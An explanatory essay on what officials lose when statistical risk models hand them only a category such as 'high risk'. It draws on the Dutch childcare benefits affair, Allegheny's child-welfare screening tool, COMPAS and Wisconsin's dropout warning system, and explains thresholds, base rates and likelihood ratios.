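# What Is Lost When an Authority Receives Only a Risk Label

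## How a risk label reaches an authority that did not produce it

A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely something is to be true of a person or a case, such as that a benefit application contains an error or that a defendant will commit another crime. Many public bodies now use statistical models to make these estimates. The officials who act on an estimate often have no part in running the model, and they may receive only a category such as "high risk" or "match", without the data or the error rates behind it. The childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands is an example documented well enough to trace an assessment from data to decision.

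### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays parents who work or study part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the benefits office, Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, ran a "risk classification model" on applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit. Each month, shortly before payment, the model computed how likely each application was to contain an error, and staff checked the highest-ranking ones by hand. In a letter to parliament on 26 November 2021, the finance ministry admitted that these reviewers did not know why an application had reached them or what its score was (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

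A new applicant selected for review received nothing until the reviewer had finished, which sometimes took several months. Someone already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. The reviewer compared the application with the legal requirements and wrote to ask for documents if anything looked wrong. The Ministerie van Financiën conceded that families lost money they were entitled to when the documents did not arrive, or when they arrived and the office failed to record them properly.

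Until the autumn of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that a reviewer who found a small part of the parent's own contribution unpaid could reject the whole claim and demand all the money back, according to a second letter, of 8 December, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). A missing signature on the childcare contract was also enough, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Repayments ran to tens of thousands of euros, and poorer families often owed more because they had received more. Parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters and who owed over €3,000 were by default also labelled "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and so lost the right to repay in instalments. Some parents were evicted, and others divorced. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

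Parents who asked what they had done wrong went years without an answer. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, an article for the European digital rights network EDRi, Merel Koning and Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty attribute this partly to civil servants not knowing why the system had picked the case. That explains only some of what went wrong. The benefits office later reviewed 2,400 old files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of what happened after selection. Among 600 childcare files that had come from the model, it found 448 letters asking for information, and 441 of them made clear what the parent had to send. Reviewers could therefore usually name the document they wanted, but they could not tell a parent why the office wanted it from that family rather than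 another. Amnesty also describes a refusal to explain decisions afterwards, which was the organisation's own doing and can be explained without the model. The same is true of its handling of reminders. Of the 221 parents in those files who had not replied in full, only 71 received the reminder that the law required before the office could stop a payment.

It is harder to say how much of the harm the model caused, and Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the practices it describes. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the state has recognised about 5,500 as victims. Most of the 80,000 had applied for rent benefit, while the recovery scheme serves childcare parents, so the proportion understates the harm. Reviewers cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the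 selected applications, but the study found no sign that they treated these applications more harshly than those from other checks. Excluding files that the researchers had chosen because they belonged to victims, 146 of 500 childcare files from the model concerned recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 from a check that selected large benefits. The comparison is weaker for rent benefit, where the control group was unsuitable. The office was also examining itself, though two outside professors validated the work.

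If the comparison holds, the harshness came from the rules applied after any selection, and the model determined who faced them. It selected poor people above all. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the office's own analysis of April 2022, found that selected childcare applicants had an average income of €14,948, against €38,485 among all recipients, and that 21 per cent of them lacked Dutch nationality, against 4 per cent. Citizenship was one of the model's indicators for years. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged that use unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The benefits office permanently stopped using the model that same month, five months after a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

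### From input data to decision

The steps are much the same wherever one body assesses and another acts, and they begin with input data. Toeslagen fed the model draft decisions containing the applicant's income, household and housing or childcare costs, and added other facts, including the number of people registered at the address. Some indicators look odd at first, such as whether the rent was divisible by ten, which the model used for rent benefit. According to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the theory was probably that a round figure did not come straight from the rental contract. Such rents appeared in 42 per cent of selected applications, compared with 6 per cent of all applications.

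The software built the model from thousands of earlier applications that staff had found correct or incorrect, deriving a weight for each indicator. Reviews of applications that the model had selected then became training examples too. If a reviewer had cut a benefit because the office mislaid a document, that application could therefore become an example of an incorrect one.

The model uses the data to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each application. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten applications scored below 0.2. The threshold is the score at which the label changes, and accounts differ on where it was. One employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that reviewers got the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. Toeslagen wrote that reviewers checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The Ministerie van Financiën explained that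 the number depended on how many reviewers were free. Reviewers cannot have received only 100 applications every month, since some 26,000 childcare selections over 80 months come to about 325 a month. If reviewer capacity determined the threshold, an application with the same score could have gone to a reviewer in a quiet month but not in a busy one.

The label is the category that is passed on in place of the score. Toeslagen's system filed the selected applications as work orders under the heading "high risk". The producer, the body that runs the model and issues the label, then transfers it to the downstream authority, the official or body that receives the label and can act on a person because of it. In the Dutch case, the data analysts who produced the label and the supervision team that received it worked in the same organisation, but the team still did not receive the reasons for the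 label. The last step is the decision, which a person always made at Toeslagen.

How much to trust a label depends on the tool's record over many cases, which a single file does not show. The base rate is the share of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs, here the share of all applications that contain an error. Staff at Toeslagen also reviewed some applications drawn at random, and a random sample like this is what one would use to estimate the base rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, here the share of applicants with correct applications whom it selected for review. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people in whom the outcome occurs. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a person with the outcome than a person without it. Reviewers cut or stopped 60 to 70 per cent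 of selected applications, but this figure counts corrections and so is not a positive predictive value. A family could lose its benefit over a badly filed document, so a correction did not always mean that the applicant had made an error.

To contest an assessment is to challenge it as wrong and seek its reversal. Applicants lodged 3,700 objections and 334 appeals in connection with nearly 93,000 selected applications. To correct an assessment is to repair it at its source and in every copy sent elsewhere, which requires knowing where the copies are. In December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that investigations into organised benefit fraud had not used the model. Four months later it retracted this statement in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). A screening team had been adding the risk scores to its assessments of suspected abuse and could pass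 them on to fraud investigators. The state secretary commissioned outside research to find out, among other things, who else had received them. The scores lacked provenance, the record of where an assessment came from, covering its input data, the model and version, the threshold, the date and any later corrections.

### Uncertainty absorption

This also happens without computers. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when a member of an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion, without the evidence or the doubts about it. *Evolving Reactions* (Weick, 2019) discusses the book's continuing influence. The recipient may disbelieve the conclusion but is badly placed to check it, and mostly has to trust the sender. Organisations need to work this way because their members cannot all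 reread everything. Toeslagen, for example, could not have checked every application by hand.

The Dutch arrangement was an extreme form, because reviewers received a task and hardly even a conclusion. This is defensible, since a reviewer who does not know the score cannot be swayed by it, and Toeslagen's reviewers were supposed to test each application afresh against the law. But they also could not direct their questions at whatever had raised the score. A reviewer who knew that an application had scored high because of, say, the distance between home and nursery could have settled the point with one telephone call. Without the reason, reviewers decided for themselves how much to demand, and the Ministerie van Financiën reported that this ranged from a few documents to full evidence over a longer period. Each extra document was another that a parent could fail to send or the office could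 lose.

People who receive a conclusion without its doubts may be surer of it than they should be, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives some reason to think so. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) proposed that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it and use its results but did not produce them. The producers are more uncertain because they know the results' weak points, and outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise are more uncertain too. He thought it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most and those ignorant of it to fear it. His leading example was the accuracy of nuclear missiles, where guidance engineers had doubts that the users of their figures did not share. He offered the pattern as a schematic one suggested by several pieces of research, so for caseworkers and judges it is a hypothesis.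 It fits their position because they work for the institution that relies on the tool, while the people who know its faults are elsewhere.

### Lost context and opacity

Amnesty International calls the Dutch model a black box, using the term in two senses. Its report's glossary defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs can be seen but whose internal workings are unknown. The summary defines it as a system whose inputs and workings are not visible to users or other parties. These are different problems, because a model is opaque if nobody, including its makers, can follow how it gets from the data to the score, while context is lost if somebody has the relevant information but it does not reach the person who has to decide.

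The reviewers struggled mostly because context had been lost. The model's scorecard listed indicators with points for each, and the points added up to the risk score. The office's own reviewers could not see this information, but an outside regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019. It could see from them that citizenship was no longer in the childcare model by October 2018.

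The model was also partly opaque. The Ministerie van Financiën maintained that nobody could state the effect of a single indicator on the risk score over time, because the model weighed indicators in combination and the weights kept changing. For example, the number of people registered at an address meant little until the model combined it with the number of children, since two people could be a parent and a child or two adults without children. This is a fair point about reconstructing seven years of scores, but a poor reason to withhold the current month's scorecard from a reviewer, who only needed to know roughly where to look.

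An opaque system's label can also come with evidence of its reliability. No engineer can trace how a large face recognition network arrives at a match, but its producer can run it on photographs of known people, count the false matches and send the count with every "match" label. A police officer who received both would not understand how the network works but would have a fair idea of how far to trust it, at least for photographs like those in the test.

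The remedies differ accordingly. Amnesty International wants governments to avoid using black box systems in high-risk settings such as fraud detection. In the Toeslagen case, that might have led to a simpler model whose scorecard still did not reach the officials handling the cases. Amnesty also wants authorities to give the people affected meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. This demand comes closer to addressing what went wrong, because officials must have that information before they can pass it on.

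The office that produces a risk label can also lose the context behind it. The *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that when Toeslagen tried in 2022 to reconstruct whom the model had selected and why, it found the work orders for 2014 but could no longer retrieve the matching indicator scores. The people selected that year are still on file as "high risk", although Toeslagen cannot tell which indicators led to the label. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already found no documentation of the model's training before March 2016.

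## What is discarded when a score becomes a label

Each person Toeslagen selected in 2014 had a score, which thresholding turned into the label "high risk". The producer chooses one or more cut-offs, compares each person's score with them and passes on the name of the band it falls into. With a cut-off of 0.8, people with scores of 0.81 and 0.99 get the same label. Someone with a score of 0.79 gets a different one, although 0.79 and 0.81 are practically the same estimate. The recipient cannot recover the score from the label, because many scores lead to the same label.

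A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of transmitting messages, covers this case. Let Y be the outcome (whether an application really contains an error, say), S the score and L the label. The mutual information I(Y; S) is the average amount by which knowing S reduces one's uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the producer computes L from S alone, then

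I(Y; L) ≤ I(Y; S).

The data-processing inequality implies that a label computed from a score cannot carry more information about the outcome than the score does. Anyone who has the score and knows the threshold can work out the label, so they can do anything with the score that they could do with the label. The label carries as much information as the score only if all the scores under each label go with the same probability of the outcome, so that the differences between those scores don't help predict it. Otherwise information is lost, and no later processing of the label can recover it.

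The inequality still holds when recipients have their own evidence, because the score plus that evidence is at least as informative as the label plus that evidence. But it concerns only what recipients could learn, not how well they use it. An official might misread a probability and make better decisions with a plain category.

### The value judgement in a threshold

Decision theory offers a way to set the threshold, starting from the two mistakes an authority can make. It can act on someone without the outcome, which is a false alarm with cost C_FP, or leave alone someone with the outcome, which is a miss with cost C_FN. Both costs count only the extra harm compared with the correct decision. Suppose the probability of the outcome is p. If the authority acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting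 is therefore better when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 0.9.

A producer that sends "high risk" for everyone above 0.2 is therefore also passing on a judgment that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The recipient can't see that judgment in the label, and the producer may not have noticed it either. If Toeslagen's threshold did move with the number of available reviewers, the office was still implicitly weighing one mistake against the other, but the ratio changed with staffing.

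Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that before accepting a hypothesis, scientists must decide how strong the evidence has to be, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to choices made well before the conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats had to classify liver slides by whether they showed a tumour and whether it was malignant, and different pathologists got different counts from the same slides. Calling borderline slides malignant risks needless regulation, while calling them benign risks overlooking a danger. A regulator who receives only the counts cannot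 tell how the pathologist classified the borderline slides.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let whoever has to act decide how bad each kind of error would be. This is in effect an argument for sending the score, and it is a good one where the threshold is concerned, since a caseworker who receives p = 0.25 does not have to adopt anyone else's view of how bad a miss is. But the score still contains value judgements, because somebody chose which outcome to predict, what counts as an instance of it and how to treat doubtful records.

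### A worked example

Suppose a producer with a threshold of 0.2 flags 100 people as "high risk". Of these, 70 have a 0.25 probability of the outcome and 30 have a 0.8 probability. The probabilities are accurate, so on average 17.5 of the 70 and 24 of the 30 have the outcome, or 41.5 people in total. The recipient is considering a harsher action than the producer had in mind, perhaps stopping a payment rather than opening a file. For the recipient, a false alarm is as bad as a miss, so it should act only when the probability is above 0.5.

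| What the recipient has and does | Acts on | Rightly | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, acts above 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 17.5 |
| Label only, acts on everyone | 100 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 0 |
| Label only, acts on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.5 |

With the scores, the recipient acts on 30 people, 24 of them rightly, and makes 23.5 mistakes in total, counting both people wrongly acted on and people missed. With the label alone, it cannot tell those 30 from the other 70. If it acts on all 100, it is right about 41 or 42 and wrong about the rest. If it knows the label's positive predictive value, 41.5 per cent, it does better by acting on no one, because 0.415 is below 0.5, but then it misses everybody who has the outcome. Picking 30 of the 100 at random would produce about 47 mistakes, which is worse than acting on no one.

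In terms of the inequality, the label carries no information within this group, because everyone has the same label. The score would have removed about 0.19 of the 0.98 bits of uncertainty about each person, or roughly a fifth.

The producer's threshold was right for its own purpose, though wrong for the recipient's. The producer weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, so flagging all 100 gives a loss of 58.5, whereas flagging only the 30 would have given 6 + 4 × 17.5 = 76.

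The recipient loses nothing by receiving only the label if it faces the same choice as the producer, with the same consequences, and has no further evidence. A recipient whose own threshold is 0.2 would act on all 100 people whether it had the scores or only the label.

The condition about further evidence is easy to overlook. Suppose the recipient shares the 0.2 threshold but finds a fact in someone's file that is three times as common among people without the outcome as among people with it, whatever their score. The fact divides the odds of the outcome by three. A person at 0.25 drops to 0.1 and a person at 0.8 drops to 0.57, so the recipient should act only on the second. With only the label, the recipient starts both people at 0.415, lowers both to 0.19, just under the threshold, and acts on neither. Authorities employ officials to examine individual cases, so this condition probably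 fails often. It still holds when the model has already used the official's evidence, because the official would be counting that evidence twice by adjusting for it again.

Where the conditions do hold, there is a good case for deliberately discarding detail. Veale (2019) made this case in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, about a model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, planned to use to offer voluntary support to families with newborn babies. A family needed a score of at least 15 to qualify. Veale saw hardly any operational use for exact scores below 15 and recommended replacing them with "Ineligible", with the exact scores stored separately if researchers needed them. Removing the number from the working system makes it harder for another office to use it for something else. Veale considered this only a light barrier, and anyone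 with a copy of the model and the family's data could recompute the score. Exact scores of 15 or more still had a use, because families at 20 would get a different programme from those at 15 to 19. Veale recommended making a retained score as coarse as its purpose allows, which requires knowing that purpose in advance.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County is better known for another model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which it introduced in August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, a call screener enters the people involved and runs the tool, which draws on county records from sources such as child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services. The software then simplifies the result several times before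 displaying it.

Version 2 of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool first estimates the probability that a child will enter court-ordered care outside the home within two years if the county investigates. The software then converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each number covering a twentieth of the children's referrals in the developers' data (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). A child with a 20 is therefore in the top 5 per cent. Because the score is a rank, a reader cannot compare it with a probability threshold such as 0.2 or 0.5 without a table for converting it back. Someone who sees only the 20 cannot tell that, in the test data, about 55 per cent of referrals with a child at that score led to a placement.

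Next, the software drops every score but the highest in the household. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, illustrates this with an imaginary family. Three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18 respectively, and the report of neglect names the five-year-old as the alleged victim. The screener sees only a result based on the 15-year-old's score, not the children's individual scores.

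The screen shows only the highest score because the county makes one decision for the household, and its staff had to assess every child on a referral even before the tool existed. But a more relevant number for that decision is the probability that a court will remove at least one of the children, which is likely to be higher for a family with scores of 18, 18 and 18 than for one with 18, 2 and 2. The screen shows the same result for both families.

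Taking the highest score among the children also raises the results. Scores of 18 to 20 make up about 15 per cent of the children's scores by design, yet 24 per cent of referrals met Vaithianathan and colleagues' definition of high risk. When the ACLU applied the household rule to data from 2010 to 2014, it labelled 33 per cent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Individual scores were distributed similarly in the two groups, except at 1 and 20, and household size did not explain the gap.

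That finding is about what the tool displays, and staff may decide otherwise. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children shrank by 31 per cent after the county introduced the tool. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool.

The last reduction replaces some scores with labels. For the highest results, the screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a score. The software then sets the decision to "investigate" by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must override it and give written reasons. For some low results, the screener sees "Low-Risk Protocol" and a recommendation not to investigate. For results in between, the screener sees the score on a bar running from green to red, and staff decide freely.

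The cut-offs have changed over the years, and published accounts of them conflict. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) dates version 1 from August 2016 to November 2018, followed by version 2. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) counts full implementation of the updated model only from 27 October 2019. The ACLU has published two different sets of cut-offs, one in its audit and one in an undated web summary by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues.

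| Version or account | High-risk label | Low-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 2016 to 2018 | 18 or more, called "mandatory screen-in" | None until November 2018 |
| Version 2 as of April 2019, in Vaithianathan and colleagues | Above 17, with a child aged 16 or younger | Below 11, with all children 12 or older |
| ACLU audit, 2023, and county summary, April 2024 | 18 or more, with a child under 16 | 12 or below, with all children 7 or older |
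| Web summary by Gerchick and colleagues, undated | 18 or more, with a child under 17 | Below 11, with no child under 7 |

The web summary seems to mix the earlier and later rules. The audit matches what the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in April 2024, so the ACLU and the county do not really disagree about the later rule. The county's 2019 documents are also inconsistent. The table in Vaithianathan and colleagues' report sets the age limit for the high-risk label at 16 or younger, but the label's wording is "Children Under Age 16 on Referral".

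Anyone reading an old file needs to know which rule applied at the time. In April 2019, a household with a highest score of 12 and children aged 8 and 10 received a number but no recommendation. Under the later rule, the same household would be labeled "Low-Risk Protocol", and the default would be not to investigate.

The county has openly stated the value judgement behind the high cut-off. For version 1, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services chose it to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. This treats missing such a child as a very serious error. The threshold is defensible for sending an investigator, whose visit is intrusive but limited, but it would be a bad one for taking a child away. The county has kept the two decisions apart by withholding the score from investigators and the courts. In 2019 the department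 was considering whether to show it to managers who oversee investigations. According to the department, investigators and caseworkers still never saw it in April 2024.

Merging 18, 19 and 20 into one label probably does little harm to the decision to investigate, because the county set the cut-off for that decision. Dropping the other children's scores seems more serious. Supervisors often overrode the high-risk default under version 1. The department attributed this partly to cases where an older child's long history with child protection had raised the score, but the allegation did not seem to staff to be abuse or neglect. A screener who sees only a single result for the household cannot tell whether an older child's history raised it.

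The result also omits which outcome the model predicted. In version 1, the number was the higher of two scores, one for removal from home and one for a further report to the hotline. A 15 could therefore mean a child in serious danger or, as Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge, parents in a custody dispute who kept calling about each other. Version 2 predicts only removal, but Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. The developers found that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries, so removal and harm are related, but a court can remove a child who would not have been harmed and leave at home one who will be.

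### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts, prisons and probation offices use to assess the risk that someone will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now called Equivant, explained the scoring in its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2015). The software first adds up weighted items to get a raw score. For the scale that predicts violence, the items include the person's age, age at first arrest and history of violence. The software then compares the raw score with those of a norm group, a reference sample of people assessed earlier. Someone whose raw score falls in the lowest tenth of that group gets a 1, and someone in the highest tenth gets a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

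"High" therefore means that a person ranks in the top 30 per cent of the norm group, whatever share of that group goes on to reoffend. A person with this label might have a 0.2 probability of reoffending where few people reoffend, or 0.8 where most do. A judge who receives only the label cannot apply the cost-based threshold, because the label does not give the probability p.

The label also depends on the choice of norm group. Northpointe has separate norm groups for men and women and for settings such as prison, jail and probation. Imagine a man whose raw score is higher than those of 72 per cent of male probationers and 55 per cent of male prisoners. He gets an 8, which is "high", if he is compared with the probationers, but a 6, which is "medium", if he is compared with the prisoners.

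Ranks are enough for some purposes. A probation office that can closely supervise 30 people can use ranks to choose which 30. But a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant has no quota to fill and needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify detention.

The three labels also don't specify where a prediction of reoffending begins. When the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in 2016 on defendants in Broward County, Florida, it needed a cutoff to count the tool's mistakes. It chose the line between "low" and "medium", so everyone who scored 5 or above counted as a predicted reoffender. A cutoff between "medium" and "high" would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses from the same scores and outcomes.

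## What "high risk" means without error rates

ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes once it had picked a threshold, but error rates are easy to misread without knowing which group each one describes. Developers usually test a tool on people whose outcomes they already know. They measure its sensitivity, which is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. An official assessing a flagged person needs to know the probability that someone who is flagged will have the outcome, which is a different figure.

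Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two. If Y is the outcome and L is the label "high risk", then

P(Y | L) = P(L | Y) × P(Y) / P(L),

where the vertical bar means "given". P(L | Y) is the sensitivity and P(Y) is the base rate. P(L) is the share of the population with the label, which takes in both the people flagged rightly and the people flagged wrongly. With s for the sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, the positive predictive value is

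PPV = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose two authorities each run the same tool on 1,000 people. In both places the tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, but the outcome is ten times as common in the first.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| People without the outcome | 800 | 980 |
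| Of these, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |

Officials in both authorities receive the same "high risk" label, but it is right two times in three in the first and only one time in seven in the second. This is because the second has only 20 people to find, while 10 per cent of the other 980, or 98 people, are wrongly flagged. The problem is worse where the base rate is tiny, as when police compare one face with a database of millions.

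Overall accuracy, the share of people the tool classifies correctly, does not show the difference. It is 88 per cent in the first authority and 90 per cent in the second, so the tool looks slightly better in the second, where most of its flags are wrong. A tool that flagged nobody in the second authority would be 98 per cent accurate.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In that form,

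odds after the label = odds before the label × (s / f).

The label multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, s / f, which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. In the first authority, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of about 67 per cent. In the second, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of about 14 per cent.

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate in the test, so it suits only an official whose cases resemble the ones tested. The likelihood ratio lets officials start from their own estimate for the person in front of them and then adjust the result for other evidence they have. Without the likelihood ratio of 8, an official has no way to weigh the label against conflicting evidence, such as a letter from an employer, and must follow one and disregard the other.

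The absence of a flag is also useful evidence. People with the outcome go unflagged 20 per cent of the time and people without it 90 per cent of the time, so a missing flag divides the odds of the outcome by 4.5, but it does not rule out the outcome for anyone.

### Matching the place, period and group

A likelihood ratio carries over to new populations better than a positive predictive value does, but not always. A fraud model that treats frequent changes of address as suspicious would flag many more honest people in a university town full of short leases. Its false positive rate would be higher there even though the residents were no less honest. A new form or a change in the law can have the same effect from one year to the next. When this happens, error rates measured elsewhere or some years ago no longer describe how the tool performs where it is used now.

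They can also differ between groups in the same place and year. The 1,000 people in the first authority might divide like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| People without the outcome | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 20% | 10% |
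| Positive predictive value | 60% | 71% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 4 | 8 |

Neither group has the overall false positive rate of 10 per cent. Among people who do not have the outcome, those in group B are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group A. An official who combined group B's base rate of 37.5 per cent with the overall likelihood ratio of 8 would conclude that a flagged member of group B has an 83 per cent chance of having the outcome, when the actual figure is 71 per cent.

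Which group the tool treats worse depends on which measure is compared. People in group B without the outcome are wrongly flagged more often than those in group A, yet a flag in group B is more likely to be correct. This follows from the formula for the positive predictive value. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool with the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both must have different predictive values. Equalising the predictive values would make sensitivity, the false positive rate or both differ between the groups. A producer who reports that a tool is "equally accurate" for two groups therefore has to specify which rate is equal.

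### The Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin labelled schoolchildren by dropout risk for about a decade, and two investigations examined how often the labels were right. In 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million in grants for struggling school districts. The governor, Scott Walker, refused the money and cut state funding for public schools by nearly $800 million. The department looked for a cheaper way to raise graduation rates and in 2012 began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), a predictive model. The Markup, whose reporter Todd Feathers investigated the system, gives this history in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

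The model estimated how likely each pupil in the middle grades was to graduate from high school within four years, so it grouped late graduates with dropouts. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 40 inputs, including test scores, race, gender, family income and school size. The software produced a score from 0 to 100 and a margin of error, which was about 3 points for nearly everyone. A pupil was "high risk" if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate" otherwise.

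A pupil was thus labelled "high risk" at an estimated 25 per cent chance of not graduating on time. Under the rule that sets the cutoff by how bad each error is, this would imply that a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm. The department instead picked 78.5 to get a suitable number of pupils into each category.

Twice a year, schools received a list of their pupils with a colour beside each name, red for high risk, yellow for moderate and green for low. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that staff could also look up the score and the margin on the department's website, along with separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. Schools had no figure for how often a red label was wrong.

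The department did publish the system's sensitivity. According to its flyer for schools, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, the system would identify over 6 in 10 future dropouts and late graduates. The flyer added that not all the pupils identified would drop out or graduate late, without giving a number, and compared the system to a car's "check engine" light. Schools also needed the false positive rate, because sensitivity alone does not show how often the system is right about the pupils it flags. In a state where 10 per cent of pupils do not graduate on time, a tool that catches 60 per cent of them is right about 87 per cent of the pupils it flags if its false positive rate is 1 per cent, and about 25 per cent of them if that rate is 20 per cent.

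### How often the red label was wrong

Perdomo and colleagues obtained the department's data and followed about 215,000 eighth-graders, in four year groups, to see who graduated.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |

Out of every 1,000 pupils, about 110 had a red label, and about 77 of those graduated on time. The Markup similarly reported that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

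Calling the label "wrong" is a little harsh, because a pupil with a 70 per cent chance of graduating could correctly be labelled "high risk" and then graduate. The label never meant that failure was more likely than not. Statewide, about 10 per cent of pupils do not graduate on time, so a red label roughly tripled the probability of that outcome. The likelihood ratio is about 4, or nearly 6 with the 7 per cent base rate that the table implies, which does not match the statewide figure. Either way, the label was informative. But a teacher who took red to mean that a child would probably fail was mistaken about most of the children on the list.

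The flyer's figure of 6 in 10 also looks too high for the red label alone. By the same rough arithmetic, between a third and a half of the pupils who did not graduate on time had red labels. Including yellow labels raises the upper estimate to 63 per cent, so the department may have been counting both.

Some of the red labels may have been counted as wrong because they led to help that worked. If a school responds to a label with tutoring and the pupil graduates as a result, the records show a false alarm. Any tool whose users act on its labels has this problem, so error rates measured before a tool goes into service can be more reliable than those measured afterwards.

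DEWS performed worse once schools were using it. Jared Knowles, who developed it, called its predictions "highly accurate" in the 2015 article *Of Needles and Haystacks* and estimated its AUC at 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pupil who will not graduate on time as riskier than a randomly chosen one who will, and guessing would give 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues measured 0.80 in practice. That is still respectable, but a model can rank pupils well and still give them very inaccurate scores. The department's website said a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. But the scores consistently understated the chance of graduating, so a school that ignored the colours and relied on the numbers would have been misled too. Non-White pupils with a score of about 60 graduated around 80 per cent of the time, and White pupils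 reached the same rate with a score of about 35.

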